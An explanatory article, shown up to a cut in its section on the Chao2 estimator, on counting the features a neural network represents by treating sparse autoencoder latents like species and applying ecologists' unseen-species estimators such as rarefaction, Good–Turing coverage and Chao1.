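# Estimating how many features a neural network represents from feature discovery curves

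## What features are and why their number is unknown

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining the numbers inside it. Much of this work aims to list the network's features. For counting purposes, a feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as that a passage is in French, that it mentions a particular bridge, or that a line of code contains an error. The longest lists now contain millions of features, and larger attempts have kept producing longer ones. Nobody knows how long a complete list would be.

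Ecologists who survey a forest have a similar difficulty, since they never catch every species in it. Over some eighty years, they and statisticians have developed ways to estimate how many species they missed. How well these methods work for features depends a good deal on how researchers find the features.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. This vector can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Looking for meaning in the individual numbers, or neurons, mostly fails. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and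 Korean text.

A direction in the space works better than a neuron. On the usual hypothesis, each feature has a direction of its own, and the activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions of whichever features are present, each scaled by how strongly it is present:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx f_1\mathbf{w}_1 + f_2\mathbf{w}_2 + \dots + f_d\mathbf{w}_d$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation vector, $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is its strength, which is zero when the feature is absent. Directions can overlap, so a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. If all the directions had to be at right angles to each other, the number of features $d$ could not exceed the number of dimensions.

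*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a small example in which three features are stored in only two numbers. Each feature has its own direction in a plane, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart. Suppose only the first feature is present, with strength 2. The two numbers then describe an arrow of length 2 in the first direction. Each feature is read back by measuring how far the arrow extends along that feature's direction, which gives 2 for the first feature and −1 for each of the others. Strengths are never negative, so an operation called ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, leaving the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0.

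The scheme gives wrong values when features occur together. If two are present at equal strength, each reads at half its true value. If all three are, the arrows cancel and the vector is zero, as it is when none is present. These errors matter less when features are rare. If each appears independently on one input in a hundred, two or more of the three occur together on about three inputs in ten thousand, so representing them in the same space causes little error overall. The width of a layer therefore puts no simple limit on the number of features in it.

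In the worked example the directions are set by construction, but in a trained network researchers have to estimate them from the activations. Bricken and colleagues also left open whether networks are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought that finding similar features in different models favoured the first view. If features are closer to a convenient description, their number depends partly on the description one chooses.

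### How a sparse autoencoder finds candidates

The standard tool for estimating the directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE: a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a latent. An SAE has two halves. The encoder computes how active each latent is, and the decoder adds up the latents' directions, weighted by those activities, to rebuild the original vector:

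$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{h} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Training adjusts the encoder weights $\mathbf{e}_i$, the offsets $b_i$ and $\mathbf{b}$, and the directions $\mathbf{d}_i$. The dictionary size $F$ stays fixed throughout. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from the company Anthropic, training minimises the average of

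$$\|\mathbf{h}-\hat{\mathbf{h}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i a_i\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, explains that this term keeps the encoder from producing sparse labels that don't preserve the original activation. The second term is a sparsity penalty, which grows with latent activity and so pushes most latents to zero on any given token. The researcher picks $\lambda$, which sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. On Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, out of as many as 34 million, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

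This objective rewards a sparse, accurate rewriting, with no term for whether it uses the network's own features. The hope is that the sparsest accurate rewriting will use them, but this can fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that relies on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. A latent is therefore only a candidate for a feature, although much of the literature, including the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, calls latents "features".

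Dead latents, which never or almost never activate, are not candidate features. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not activate over a sample of ten million tokens. By that test, about 2% of the latents in their smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest.

### Dictionary size is a choice

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons, and did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096. The SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. The researchers chose these sizes, all powers of two, so they don't show how many features the model has.

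Templeton and colleagues looked for the dictionary size that gave the lowest loss and found that it grew with the amount of computing they allowed. As they allowed more, the loss kept falling along a smooth power law over the range they tested, with no kink to mark the point where the dictionary had become big enough.

The larger dictionaries also contained new latents that people could interpret. Some came from feature splitting. The 1-million dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the 4-million dictionary had two, and the 34-million dictionary had eleven narrower ones. Others seemed to be newly found features, such as a group of latents about earthquakes in the two larger dictionaries that had no nearby counterpart in the smallest. Even the largest dictionary had obvious gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs when asked, but the team found latents for only about 60%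 of them.

This matters because a full inventory of features would be very useful. Bricken and colleagues saw no way to "understand, search or enumerate" the internal states of a large network unless those states break up into independent parts that people can study one at a time. The later team found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet related to deception, power-seeking and dangerous content. Finding such a latent is informative, but failing to find one means little without some idea of how many features are missing. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *quick thoughts on scaling monosemanticity*, the Anthropic researchers thought it likely that they were "orders of magnitude short", and that getting every feature in every layer would take much more computing than training the model had. In the discussion under *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, one commenter offered 500 million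 features as a reasonable guess, about fifteen times the size of the largest dictionary the team had trained.

### An early attempt to read off the number

People asked how many features there were almost as soon as they began training SAEs on language models. In 2022 a group of researchers built a synthetic test with a known number of features. They placed 512 feature directions at random in a 256-dimensional space, mixed about five of them at a time, and trained SAEs on the mixtures. The SAEs recovered nearly all the directions whenever the dictionary had between one and eight times as many latents as there were features. An oversized dictionary therefore did little harm in this test, but on a real network the researchers still needed a way to tell when the dictionary was too large.

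Researchers have proposed three ways to tell whether a dictionary has enough latents to match the true number of features. Dead latents should appear once the dictionary exceeds that number, because there are no features left for the extra latents to represent. The loss, plotted against the sparsity penalty, should have a flat basin if the dictionary is large enough. And a dictionary should agree best with larger ones when it is the right size, on the reasoning that there are many possible incorrect dictionaries but only one correct one.

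In a small real model with 31 million parameters and 256-dimensional activation vectors, all three signs were unclear. The loss had no clear peak from which to read a size. The average similarity between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4, where 1 would mean identical directions. Even with 102,400 latents, none were dead. At face value, that last result implied more than 100,000 features, or over 400 per dimension. The researchers called the evidence very weak and suspected, among other things, that they had trained on too little data.

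The agreement test also had a flaw that more data would not fix. A dictionary that is far too small will agree very well with a larger one if it has learned the most common features. In the synthetic data, agreement seems to have been highest for a dictionary half the right size.

Later work also undercut the dead-latent test by suggesting that a latent may be dead because training failed to put it to use, even if the dictionary has not run out of features to find. On Claude 3 Sonnet, a 32-fold increase in dictionary size produced only about 11 times as many living latents, but Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead ones. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI made changes that left few dead latents even at the largest sizes they tried.

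### Butterflies and the discovery curve

In the early 1940s the British naturalist Alexander Corbet came home from two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he could expect to catch in another two years. Corbet had caught 118 species exactly once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times, and so on up to species he had caught in large numbers. Fisher used only these counts to estimate that he would catch about 75 new species.

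He could do this because the rarely caught species give information about the species that were missed. If a collector has seen a great many species only once, there are probably many others he has not seen at all. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) remarks that unseen types are easily mistaken for nonexistent ones, especially when looking at a long list. Statisticians later applied the same reasoning to Shakespeare, treating his known writings as the sample and his distinct words as the species, to estimate how many words he knew but never used.

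A discovery curve graphs this process by plotting the number of distinct kinds found so far against the effort spent looking. It climbs steeply at first and then more and more slowly, as kinds already found make up more of each catch. The correspondence for features is roughly as follows.

| Butterflies in a forest | Features in a network |
|---|---|
| Species | Feature |
| One individual caught | One activation: a latent active on one token |
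| One trap-night | One unit of sampling effort |
| List of species caught | Distinct latents found, after merging those that match |
| Richness: all species, caught or not | Richness: all features, found or not |

The third row hides a decision, because there are at least three kinds of effort to increase.

The simplest approach is to sample more text, running one SAE over more and more documents and recording when each latent first activates. This is the closest match to trapping, but the curve can never rise above the number of latents in that SAE, so a plateau may reflect only the dictionary's size. Documents are a better sampling unit than tokens because neighbouring tokens share a topic. Similarly, Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, points out that butterflies of one species cluster together, so it is more plausible to treat the days of a collecting trip as independent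 than the specimens.

Effort can also be measured in training runs. Researchers can retrain the SAE from a different random starting point and count the latents that have no match in earlier runs. The items sampled are then latents, and each latent's count is the number of runs in which it appears. How many new latents another run adds depends heavily on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of latents were stable across runs when the SAE used 64 active latents per input and a billion training tokens, and almost none were stable when it used 256 active latents.

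The remaining option is to increase the dictionary size, as the Anthropic team did when it went from 1 million to 34 million latents. This has the best chance of finding features that were missing. But it also splits old latents, so unlike in a butterfly survey, the items already counted can change.

Whichever unit one picks, the hope is that the shape of the curve reveals the total number of features, or at least puts a bound on it. Estimating the total is harder than what Fisher did. Eriksson distinguishes "how much will we discover?" from "how much could one discover?", and Corbet had asked only the first question, about a second trip as long as his first.

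The second question is also answerable in the easiest case, where all species are equally common. If a forest holds $K$ such species, the chance that a given one is still unseen after $n$ catches is $(1-1/K)^n$, or about $e^{-n/K}$. With 1,000 species, 1,000 catches turn up about 632 of them, 3,000 about 950 and 5,000 about 993. The curve visibly flattens, so one can read the total from it.

If the same forest also had a million very rare species, each making up one catch in a billion, together they would account for one catch in a thousand, or about five of the first 5,000 catches. A collector would have found about 998 species instead of 993, and the curve would look nearly the same, even though the forest had a thousand times as many species.

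Features could well resemble the second forest. In the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text. Templeton and colleagues estimated from this pattern that isolating a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with something like a billion alive latents. Their largest dictionary had about 12 million.

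## Deciding what counts as one feature

Corbet could recognise when he had caught the same butterfly species twice, but repeated latents are harder to recognise. Each SAE numbers its latents in an arbitrary order, so two SAEs trained on the same layer may contain the same latent under different numbers and with slightly different weights. Plotting a discovery curve therefore requires a rule for when two latents count as the same feature, and the count is quite sensitive to that rule.

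### Matching latents from two dictionaries

Most researchers compare directions. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, use the decoder, because training also shapes the encoder weights to avoid interference from other latents, whereas the decoder direction determines the latent's effect on later layers. They measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions:

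$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}'_j)=\frac{\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}'_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}'_j\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Bussmann and Leask worked mainly on GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI language model whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions. With that many dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero.

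They trained one dictionary of 768 latents and another of 1,536 on the same layer. One latent in the larger dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with a latent in the smaller one, and both responded strongly to the word "with". Another latent in the larger dictionary responded to "make sure", while its closest match in the smaller one, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, responded to words like "suggest" and "note".

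The next step is to pair the latents. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in one dictionary with the most similar latent in the other, so several may share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) prefer one-to-one matching and run the algorithm separately on the encoder and decoder weights. They count a latent as shared only if both runs give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

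The choice of matching method hardly matters when the dictionaries are the same size. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both methods and got nearly the same set of matched latents, with an overlap of 0.978 (1 would be identical). The choice matters a lot when the sizes differ, because pairing 1,536 latents one-to-one with 768 leaves at least half of the larger dictionary without partners, and so would count many narrower versions of old latents as new.

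The last choice is the matching threshold, the similarity above which two latents count as the same. Bussmann and Leask called their value of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, but they supported it with an experiment. They inserted each latent from the larger dictionary into the smaller one, one at a time, and measured the change in reconstruction error. Latents with low similarity to anything already there mostly reduced the error, which suggests that they added information. Latents with high similarity mostly increased it, because part of the activation was then reconstructed twice. The effect changed sign at a similarity of around 0.7.

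Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, and found the change at about 0.4. The threshold therefore has to be reset for each model, and perhaps for each kind of SAE.

Latents with similar decoder directions should also respond to the same text. Leask and colleagues checked this on GPT-2 and found that, among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, decoder similarity accounted for 87% of the variation in how similarly the latents activated. At high similarity, comparing decoders is therefore a good substitute for comparing activations, and it takes less compute. The Gemma threshold of 0.4 is below the range they checked, so it would be safer to compare activations as well at that threshold.

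### How the count moves with the threshold

Paulo and Belrose describe five pairs of latents from two training runs on Pythia 160M, another small language model. In the pair with a cosine similarity of 0.97, both latents respond to adverbs of frequency such as "often". At 0.75, both respond to percent signs. At 0.44, one responds to abbreviations in legal citations and the other to punctuation. At 0.27, one responds to articles and other common words in legal language, and the other to punctuation and short joining words. At 0.10, one responds to country names abbreviated in Supreme Court citations, and the other to fragments inside longer words.

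Suppose these ten latents were the whole catalogue, and no others among them matched. The count would then depend on the threshold as follows.

| Matching threshold | Pairs merged | Distinct kinds | Kinds found in one run only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The example descriptions make the 0.7 cutoff look better than it should, because for pairs below 0.7, Paulo and Belrose deliberately chose cases where one latent had a good description and the other a poor one.

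The last column gives the number of singletons, the kinds found exactly once. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.4 reduces the number of kinds from nine to seven but halves the number of singletons. Since Fisher's method relied on the rarely caught species, a badly chosen threshold would distort an estimate of the unseen features more than the count of the seen ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold on full dictionaries of 16,384 latents. For every type of SAE they tried, raising it reduced the share of latents that reappeared in nearly every run. The ranking of the types stayed the same throughout, so the threshold affects the absolute numbers much more than the comparison between SAEs.

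### Feature splitting

The weekday feature splits in a larger dictionary, much as the San Francisco feature did in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. In the discussion under their post, Bussmann and Leask mention that one latent in the 768-latent dictionary responds to weekdays in general. In a dictionary of 49,152 latents, they found seven latents that each responded to a single day and three that responded to several days. Counting each latent as a feature would raise the number of weekday features from one to ten, although the small dictionary already had a latent for weekdays.

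Matching doesn't reliably undo this. The general weekday direction was close to the average of the single-day directions. Suppose it is exactly the average of $n$ directions of equal length, and every two of these have a cosine of $c$. Then the cosine between the average and any one of them is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)c}{n}}$$

For seven days with $c=0.5$, the cosine between each day and the general latent is about 0.76. At a threshold of 0.7, every day matches the general latent, but no two days match each other. If $c$ were 0.3, the cosine would be about 0.63, and all seven days would count as new.

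The first case shows that matching isn't transitive, because Monday matches "weekday" and "weekday" matches Tuesday, but Monday doesn't match Tuesday. Merging all latents linked by a chain of matches leaves one kind out of the eight latents. Going through the latents in order and dropping any that match one already kept leaves one kind if "weekday" comes first, but seven if Monday does. So counting features requires a rule for chains of matches as well as a threshold.

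### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to spot. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that detect a word's first letter in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to detect words starting with S. It was active on most of them but inactive on "short", even though the model could spell that word. A different latent, specific to "short", was active instead.

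The direction of the "short" latent included some of the "starts with S" direction. It was only about a fifth as well aligned with that direction as the main latent, but about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect after the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its direction. The "short" latent had therefore been supplying the information about the first letter.

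The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to build a general feature into the latent for a more specific one. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so an SAE with clean latents for "short" and "starts with S" would need two active latents for the word. An SAE that builds "starts with S" into the "short" latent needs only one, and the reconstruction is just as good.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in synthetic data with four features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then changed the data so that one feature, present on 5% of inputs, occurred only alongside another, present on 25%. The latent for the more common feature stopped responding whenever the rarer one was present, which should leave it active on about 20% of inputs. The direction of the rarer feature's latent became the sum of the two features'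 directions.

In this example the SAE still has four latents for four features, so the total is right, but the occurrence counts are wrong, which affects any estimator that uses them. A general feature with many specific ones beneath it could lose most of its occurrences this way and look rare. Absorption also complicates matching. The sum of two perpendicular directions of equal length has a cosine of about 0.707 with each, so the merged latent would match both original features at a threshold of 0.7 and neither at 0.71.

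Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. They thought their measure probably missed some cases, because it counted absorption only when the main latents were completely inactive and a single other latent dominated. Shi and colleagues caution that the reported rates apply to this spelling task and this way of measuring, and that the simple mathematical case with two perpendicular features doesn't prove that the best possible SAE would show absorption.

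### New latents and finer versions of old ones

To find how much of a larger dictionary is new, Bussmann and Leask compared its latents with those in a smaller dictionary. They called a latent novel if its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller dictionary was at most 0.7. They called the rest reconstruction latents, meaning that they repeat or refine something already in the smaller dictionary.

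Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 (43%) were novel, although the post's summary gives 35%. The other 879 were reconstruction latents. Adding a novel latent to the smaller dictionary reduced the error in 628 of the 657 cases. Adding a reconstruction latent increased the error in 598 cases and reduced it in the other 281. The cosine threshold and the error test therefore gave different results for 310 latents, about one in five. Most of these were latents that the threshold counted as old even though they improved the reconstruction, so by the error test, the threshold is more likely to miss a new latent than to count an old one as new.

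Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. Leask and colleagues conclude that smaller dictionaries omit some information as well as describing some of it coarsely. Random variation between training runs can't explain much of this in their SAEs, because 94% of latents had a match above 0.7 when they compared dictionaries of the same size.

Bussmann and Leask also, in effect, merged the dictionaries into one catalogue. They started with the 768-latent dictionary and went through the larger ones in order of size, keeping only latents whose cosine similarity with every latent already kept was below 0.7. The dictionaries up to 49,152 latents contained 97,536 latents in total, of which they kept about 40,000.

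This count of distinct latents under a fixed rule still includes latents that overlap. Two latents counted as distinct could have a cosine similarity of up to 0.7, and adding many of them made the SAE overshoot in the directions they shared until the researchers retrained the decoder. A merged dictionary of 10,485 latents had about 110 active per token, compared with about 44 for an ordinary dictionary of 12,288.

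### Taking latents apart

Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller one, which splitting alone wouldn't explain. Leask and colleagues suggest that these latents are combinations. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine, one for each coloured shape, and use only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, even though they contain no extra information. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 latents would become 100.

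To test whether latents were combinations, the team trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary for GPT-2. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each original direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. It split a latent for the Android operating system into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

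The team checked whether the parts described the original latent. They gave a language model descriptions of the parts and asked it to pick the latent out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE about the same size as the meta-SAE. When the team replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the nearest ones from the ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse.

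This is good evidence that many latents in the large dictionary are partly combinations. It is weaker evidence that they are only combinations, because the meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions. The meta-SAE also can't provide the true number of features, because the researchers chose its size of 2,304 too. They say that their methods don't identify the right units or dictionary size, and that they tested only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

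### Lumpers, splitters and coastlines

Taxonomists have long had a version of this dispute, between lumpers, who prefer a few broad species, and splitters, who prefer many narrow ones. For a long time most zoologists treated giraffes as a single species, but many now divide the same animals into four, mainly on genetic evidence.

For many animals, biologists can decide whether two populations are one species by whether they interbreed, which doesn't depend on how anyone classifies them. This test doesn't work for bacteria, so microbiologists have often grouped them by the similarity of one gene, customarily with a 97% cut-off, and applied the ecologists' estimators to the groups. The resulting estimate is useful as long as readers remember that it counts groups defined by that cut-off. Researchers do something similar when they group latents with a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.7.

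One position is that features can be counted once someone fixes a rule for what counts as one. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe an ideal in which latents and concepts correspond one to one, at a level of detail stated in advance. A layer then has some ideal number of concepts. A dictionary with fewer latents than that must leave concepts out or make single latents cover several, and one with more must contain dead or duplicate latents. But they accept that nobody has a full list of a language model's concepts, so researchers can only check the correspondence indirectly, and the results depend on the level of detail they choose.

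The opposing position is that there are no natural units to count, so the total depends on how finely you divide things, just as the length of a coastline depends on the ruler. A shorter ruler follows more bays and headlands and gives a greater length. On Lewis Fry Richardson's measurements, the west coast of Britain gets roughly a fifth longer each time the ruler is halved, with no sign of converging. Paulo and Belrose come close to this view when they describe finding features as looking for useful ways to divide the activation space into categories, which can themselves be divided further.

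In the discussion section of their 2023 paper for Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Bricken and colleagues thought that the "correct number of features" might not be a well-posed idea, particularly if some features are continuous families instead of single directions. They also considered that there might instead be a true number, with larger dictionaries showing the same features at a finer resolution. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models how continuous families affect SAEs as the SAEs grow.

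Both positions accept that feature counts can be compared if they use the same rule for what counts as one feature, just as someone with a fixed ruler can measure Britain and Norway and say correctly which has the longer coast. They disagree about whether the count converges as the rule becomes finer, and several kinds of evidence bear on that.

If most latents either match almost perfectly or hardly match at all, any similarity threshold in between gives nearly the same feature count. Such a gap would favour the view that features are natural units. Paulo and Belrose found these two peaks when they compared training runs with dictionaries of the same size. Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes and found a cluster of close matches and a long tail of weaker ones, so the count there depends more on the threshold.

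A measure that levels off as the dictionary grows would also help. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compute an effective number of features, $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the latents' shares of total activation. They report that, with suitable regularisation, this number converges as the dictionary grows. But it gives rare features very little weight, so it could converge while the number of features kept rising. For the forest with 1,000 common species and a million very rare ones, the formula gives about 1,015.

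If a dictionary ten times larger still had one latent for each day of the week, the days would look like real units. If Monday kept dividing, first into Mondays in news reports and Mondays in diaries and then further, the number of features would be more like the length of a coastline, which grows as it is measured more finely. A commenter on the stitching post proposed also checking whether the narrower latents are ever active together. If they rarely are, they look like separate alternatives, but if they usually appear in mixtures, they may just be different ways of dividing up one continuous region.

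Unstable latents don't by themselves show that there are no stable units, because an SAE can fail to find units that exist. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents which almost never reappeared in other runs still occupied much the same region of activation space from run to run. They then built synthetic data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Different training runs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a latent from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

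The most useful evidence would come from the network's behaviour, which could help decide whether two latents are one feature, much as interbreeding helps decide whether two animal populations are one species. Bricken and colleagues found hundreds of latents for the word "the" in different contexts, including one for "the" in physics. If the network represented "the" and physics separately, its predictions would be roughly the sum of two effects, one favouring words that follow "the" and one favouring words common in physics. If its predictions are sharper than that sum, it represents the combination as a distinct feature. They expected this to be true to some extent, which would make at least some of the narrow latents features rather than by-products of the sparsity penalty.

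## How ecologists estimate the number of species they have not seen

Once a matching rule is in place, a catalogue of features lists how many times each feature was found, just as a naturalist's notebook lists how many times each species was seen. Ecologists' estimators need little more than these counts. Let $n$ be the number of observations, $S_{\text{obs}}$ the number of species in the sample, and $s_k$ the number of species that appear exactly $k$ times. The number of species that live in the forest but don't appear in the sample, $s_0$, is unknown. The richness is $S = S_{\text{obs}} + s_0$.

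The main example is an invented sample in which a collector makes 10,000 observations and finds 500 species. Of these, 100 are singletons and 40 are doubletons, which appear exactly twice.

### Rarefaction

Suppose two collectors work in different forests, one for a month and the other for a year. The second will probably have the longer species list even if the forests are identical. Rarefaction puts them on equal terms by shrinking the larger sample. The collector draws a random subsample of $m$ observations, counts the species in it, and repeats this many times to get an average. A formula gives the same average without any drawing:

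$$S(m)=\sum_{k\ge 1}s_k\left[1-\binom{n-k}{m}\Big/\binom{n}{m}\right]$$

The ratio of binomial coefficients is the chance that all $k$ observations of a species fall outside the subsample. If the subsample is half of a large sample, this chance is close to $1/2^k$.

Corbet's butterfly collection contains 620 species and 9,031 specimens, according to *A more reliable species richness estimator based on the Gamma–Poisson model* (Chiu, 2023). Rarefying it to a random half of its specimens would lose about 59 of the 118 species that appear once, 18 or 19 of the 74 that appear twice, 5 or 6 of the 44 that appear three times, and very few others. The total loss is about 86 species, so half the trapping would have produced about 534.

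Plotting $S(m)$ against $m$ gives a discovery curve that does not depend on the order in which specimens arrived. The curve allows fair comparisons between samples, but it stops at the actual sample size, so it cannot predict what a larger sample would contain. Removing one observation at random shortens the species list only if that observation is a singleton, which happens with probability $s_1/n$. This probability is the slope of the curve at its right-hand end. In the main example the slope is 100/10,000, or one new species per hundred observations.

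### Sample coverage

The same ratio estimates the chance that the next observation will belong to a species that is missing from the sample. I. J. Good published this result in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. To see why it works, let $p_i$ be species $i$'s share of the forest. The species is absent from $n$ observations with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, and it then turns up in the next one with probability $p_i$. Adding over species gives the chance that the next observation is new:

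$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$$

In a sample of $n+1$ observations, the expected number of singletons is $(n+1)$ times that sum. Dividing the number of singletons by the sample size therefore gives, on average, the right answer for a sample one observation smaller. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, note that the resulting bias is at most of order $1/n$ and that the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, whatever the shares are.

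Sample coverage, the share of all occurrences that belong to species already found, is one minus this chance, so its estimate is $1 - s_1/n$. The estimate is 99% for the main example and 98.7% for Corbet's butterflies.

Even at 99% coverage, the collector's list can be missing more than 1% of the species, because coverage weights each species by how common it is and a great many rare species can make up the remaining 1%.

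### Chao1

Anne Chao's estimator of 1984, which ecologists call Chao1, uses the singletons and doubletons to put a number on the missing species:

$$\hat S_{\text{Chao1}} = S_{\text{obs}}+\frac{s_1^2}{2s_2}$$

In the main example the second term is $100^2/(2\times 40)=125$, so the estimate is 625 species. The sample has 99% coverage but is missing a fifth of the species. The 125 missing species together make up 1% of all occurrences, or 0.008% each on average. At that rate, the collector would expect to see a given missing species 0.8 times in 10,000 observations, so it isn't surprising that many were never seen. For Corbet's butterflies the formula gives 94 missing species and a total of 714.

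The proof is short. Let $\lambda_i$ be the expected number of times that species $i$ appears in the sample. If the observations are independent, the actual number roughly follows a Poisson distribution. Species $i$ then appears zero times with probability $e^{-\lambda_i}$, once with probability $\lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i}$, and twice with probability $\tfrac12\lambda_i^2e^{-\lambda_i}$. Adding over all species gives the expected counts:

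$$E[s_0]=\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i},\qquad E[s_1]=\sum_i\lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i},\qquad E[s_2]=\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i^2e^{-\lambda_i}$$

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality holds that $(\sum a_ib_i)^2\le(\sum a_i^2)(\sum b_i^2)$ for any two lists of numbers. Setting $a_i=e^{-\lambda_i/2}$ and $b_i=\lambda_ie^{-\lambda_i/2}$ turns it into

$$E[s_1]^2\le E[s_0]\cdot 2E[s_2],\qquad\text{so}\qquad E[s_0]\ge\frac{E[s_1]^2}{2E[s_2]}$$

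*Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* (Rajaraman, Chandra and colleagues, 2020) gives essentially this argument. Chao1 replaces the expected counts with the observed ones, so it estimates a lower bound on the number of species. A single estimate can still exceed the true total by chance.

The two sides are equal only when every $\lambda_i$ is the same. In the main example, 278 rare species, each expected to appear 0.8 times, would produce about 125 missing species, 100 singletons and 40 doubletons. If some of these species are rarer than others, more than 125 are missing.

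Chiu simulated communities of 1,000 species and drew 2,000 observations from each. When all species were equally common, Chao1 averaged 1,000.5. When their shares followed an exponential distribution, a standard ecological model, it averaged 832, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true number in about 1% of the simulated samples. The usual interval for the main example, 574 to 710, accounts for random variation in the numbers of singletons and doubletons, but not for the gap between the lower bound and the true number of species.

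Because the estimate depends on so few counts, it is also sensitive to changes in them. Suppose a looser matching threshold merged 50 of the 100 singletons into kinds that had already appeared many times. The list would shrink by 10%, from 500 to 450, but the estimated number of missing kinds would fall by 75%, from 125 to 31.

Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) study this fragility in small samples in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*. In their worked example, a language model answers one question 15 times, and the answers have six distinct meanings. Three meanings occur once, two occur twice and one occurs eight times. The example assumes that another 21 meanings, each with a 1% chance per answer, never came up. The Good–Turing formula puts the chance of a new meaning at 3/15, or 20%, close to the true 21%. The Chao formula estimates 2.25 missing meanings, against the true 21. If one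 of the meanings that occurred twice had occurred once, and the most common meaning nine times, the Chao formula would have given 8.

### Chao2 and data where many kinds occur together

Chao1 needs a count of individuals. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, point out that individuals are hard to define for microbes and clonal plants, and hard to count in a flock or herd. Ecologists often prefer to record only whether each species is present in each of $T$ sampling units, such as traps or timed surveys. Let $Q_1$ be the number of species present in exactly one unit and $Q_2$ the number present in exactly two. The Chao2 estimator is

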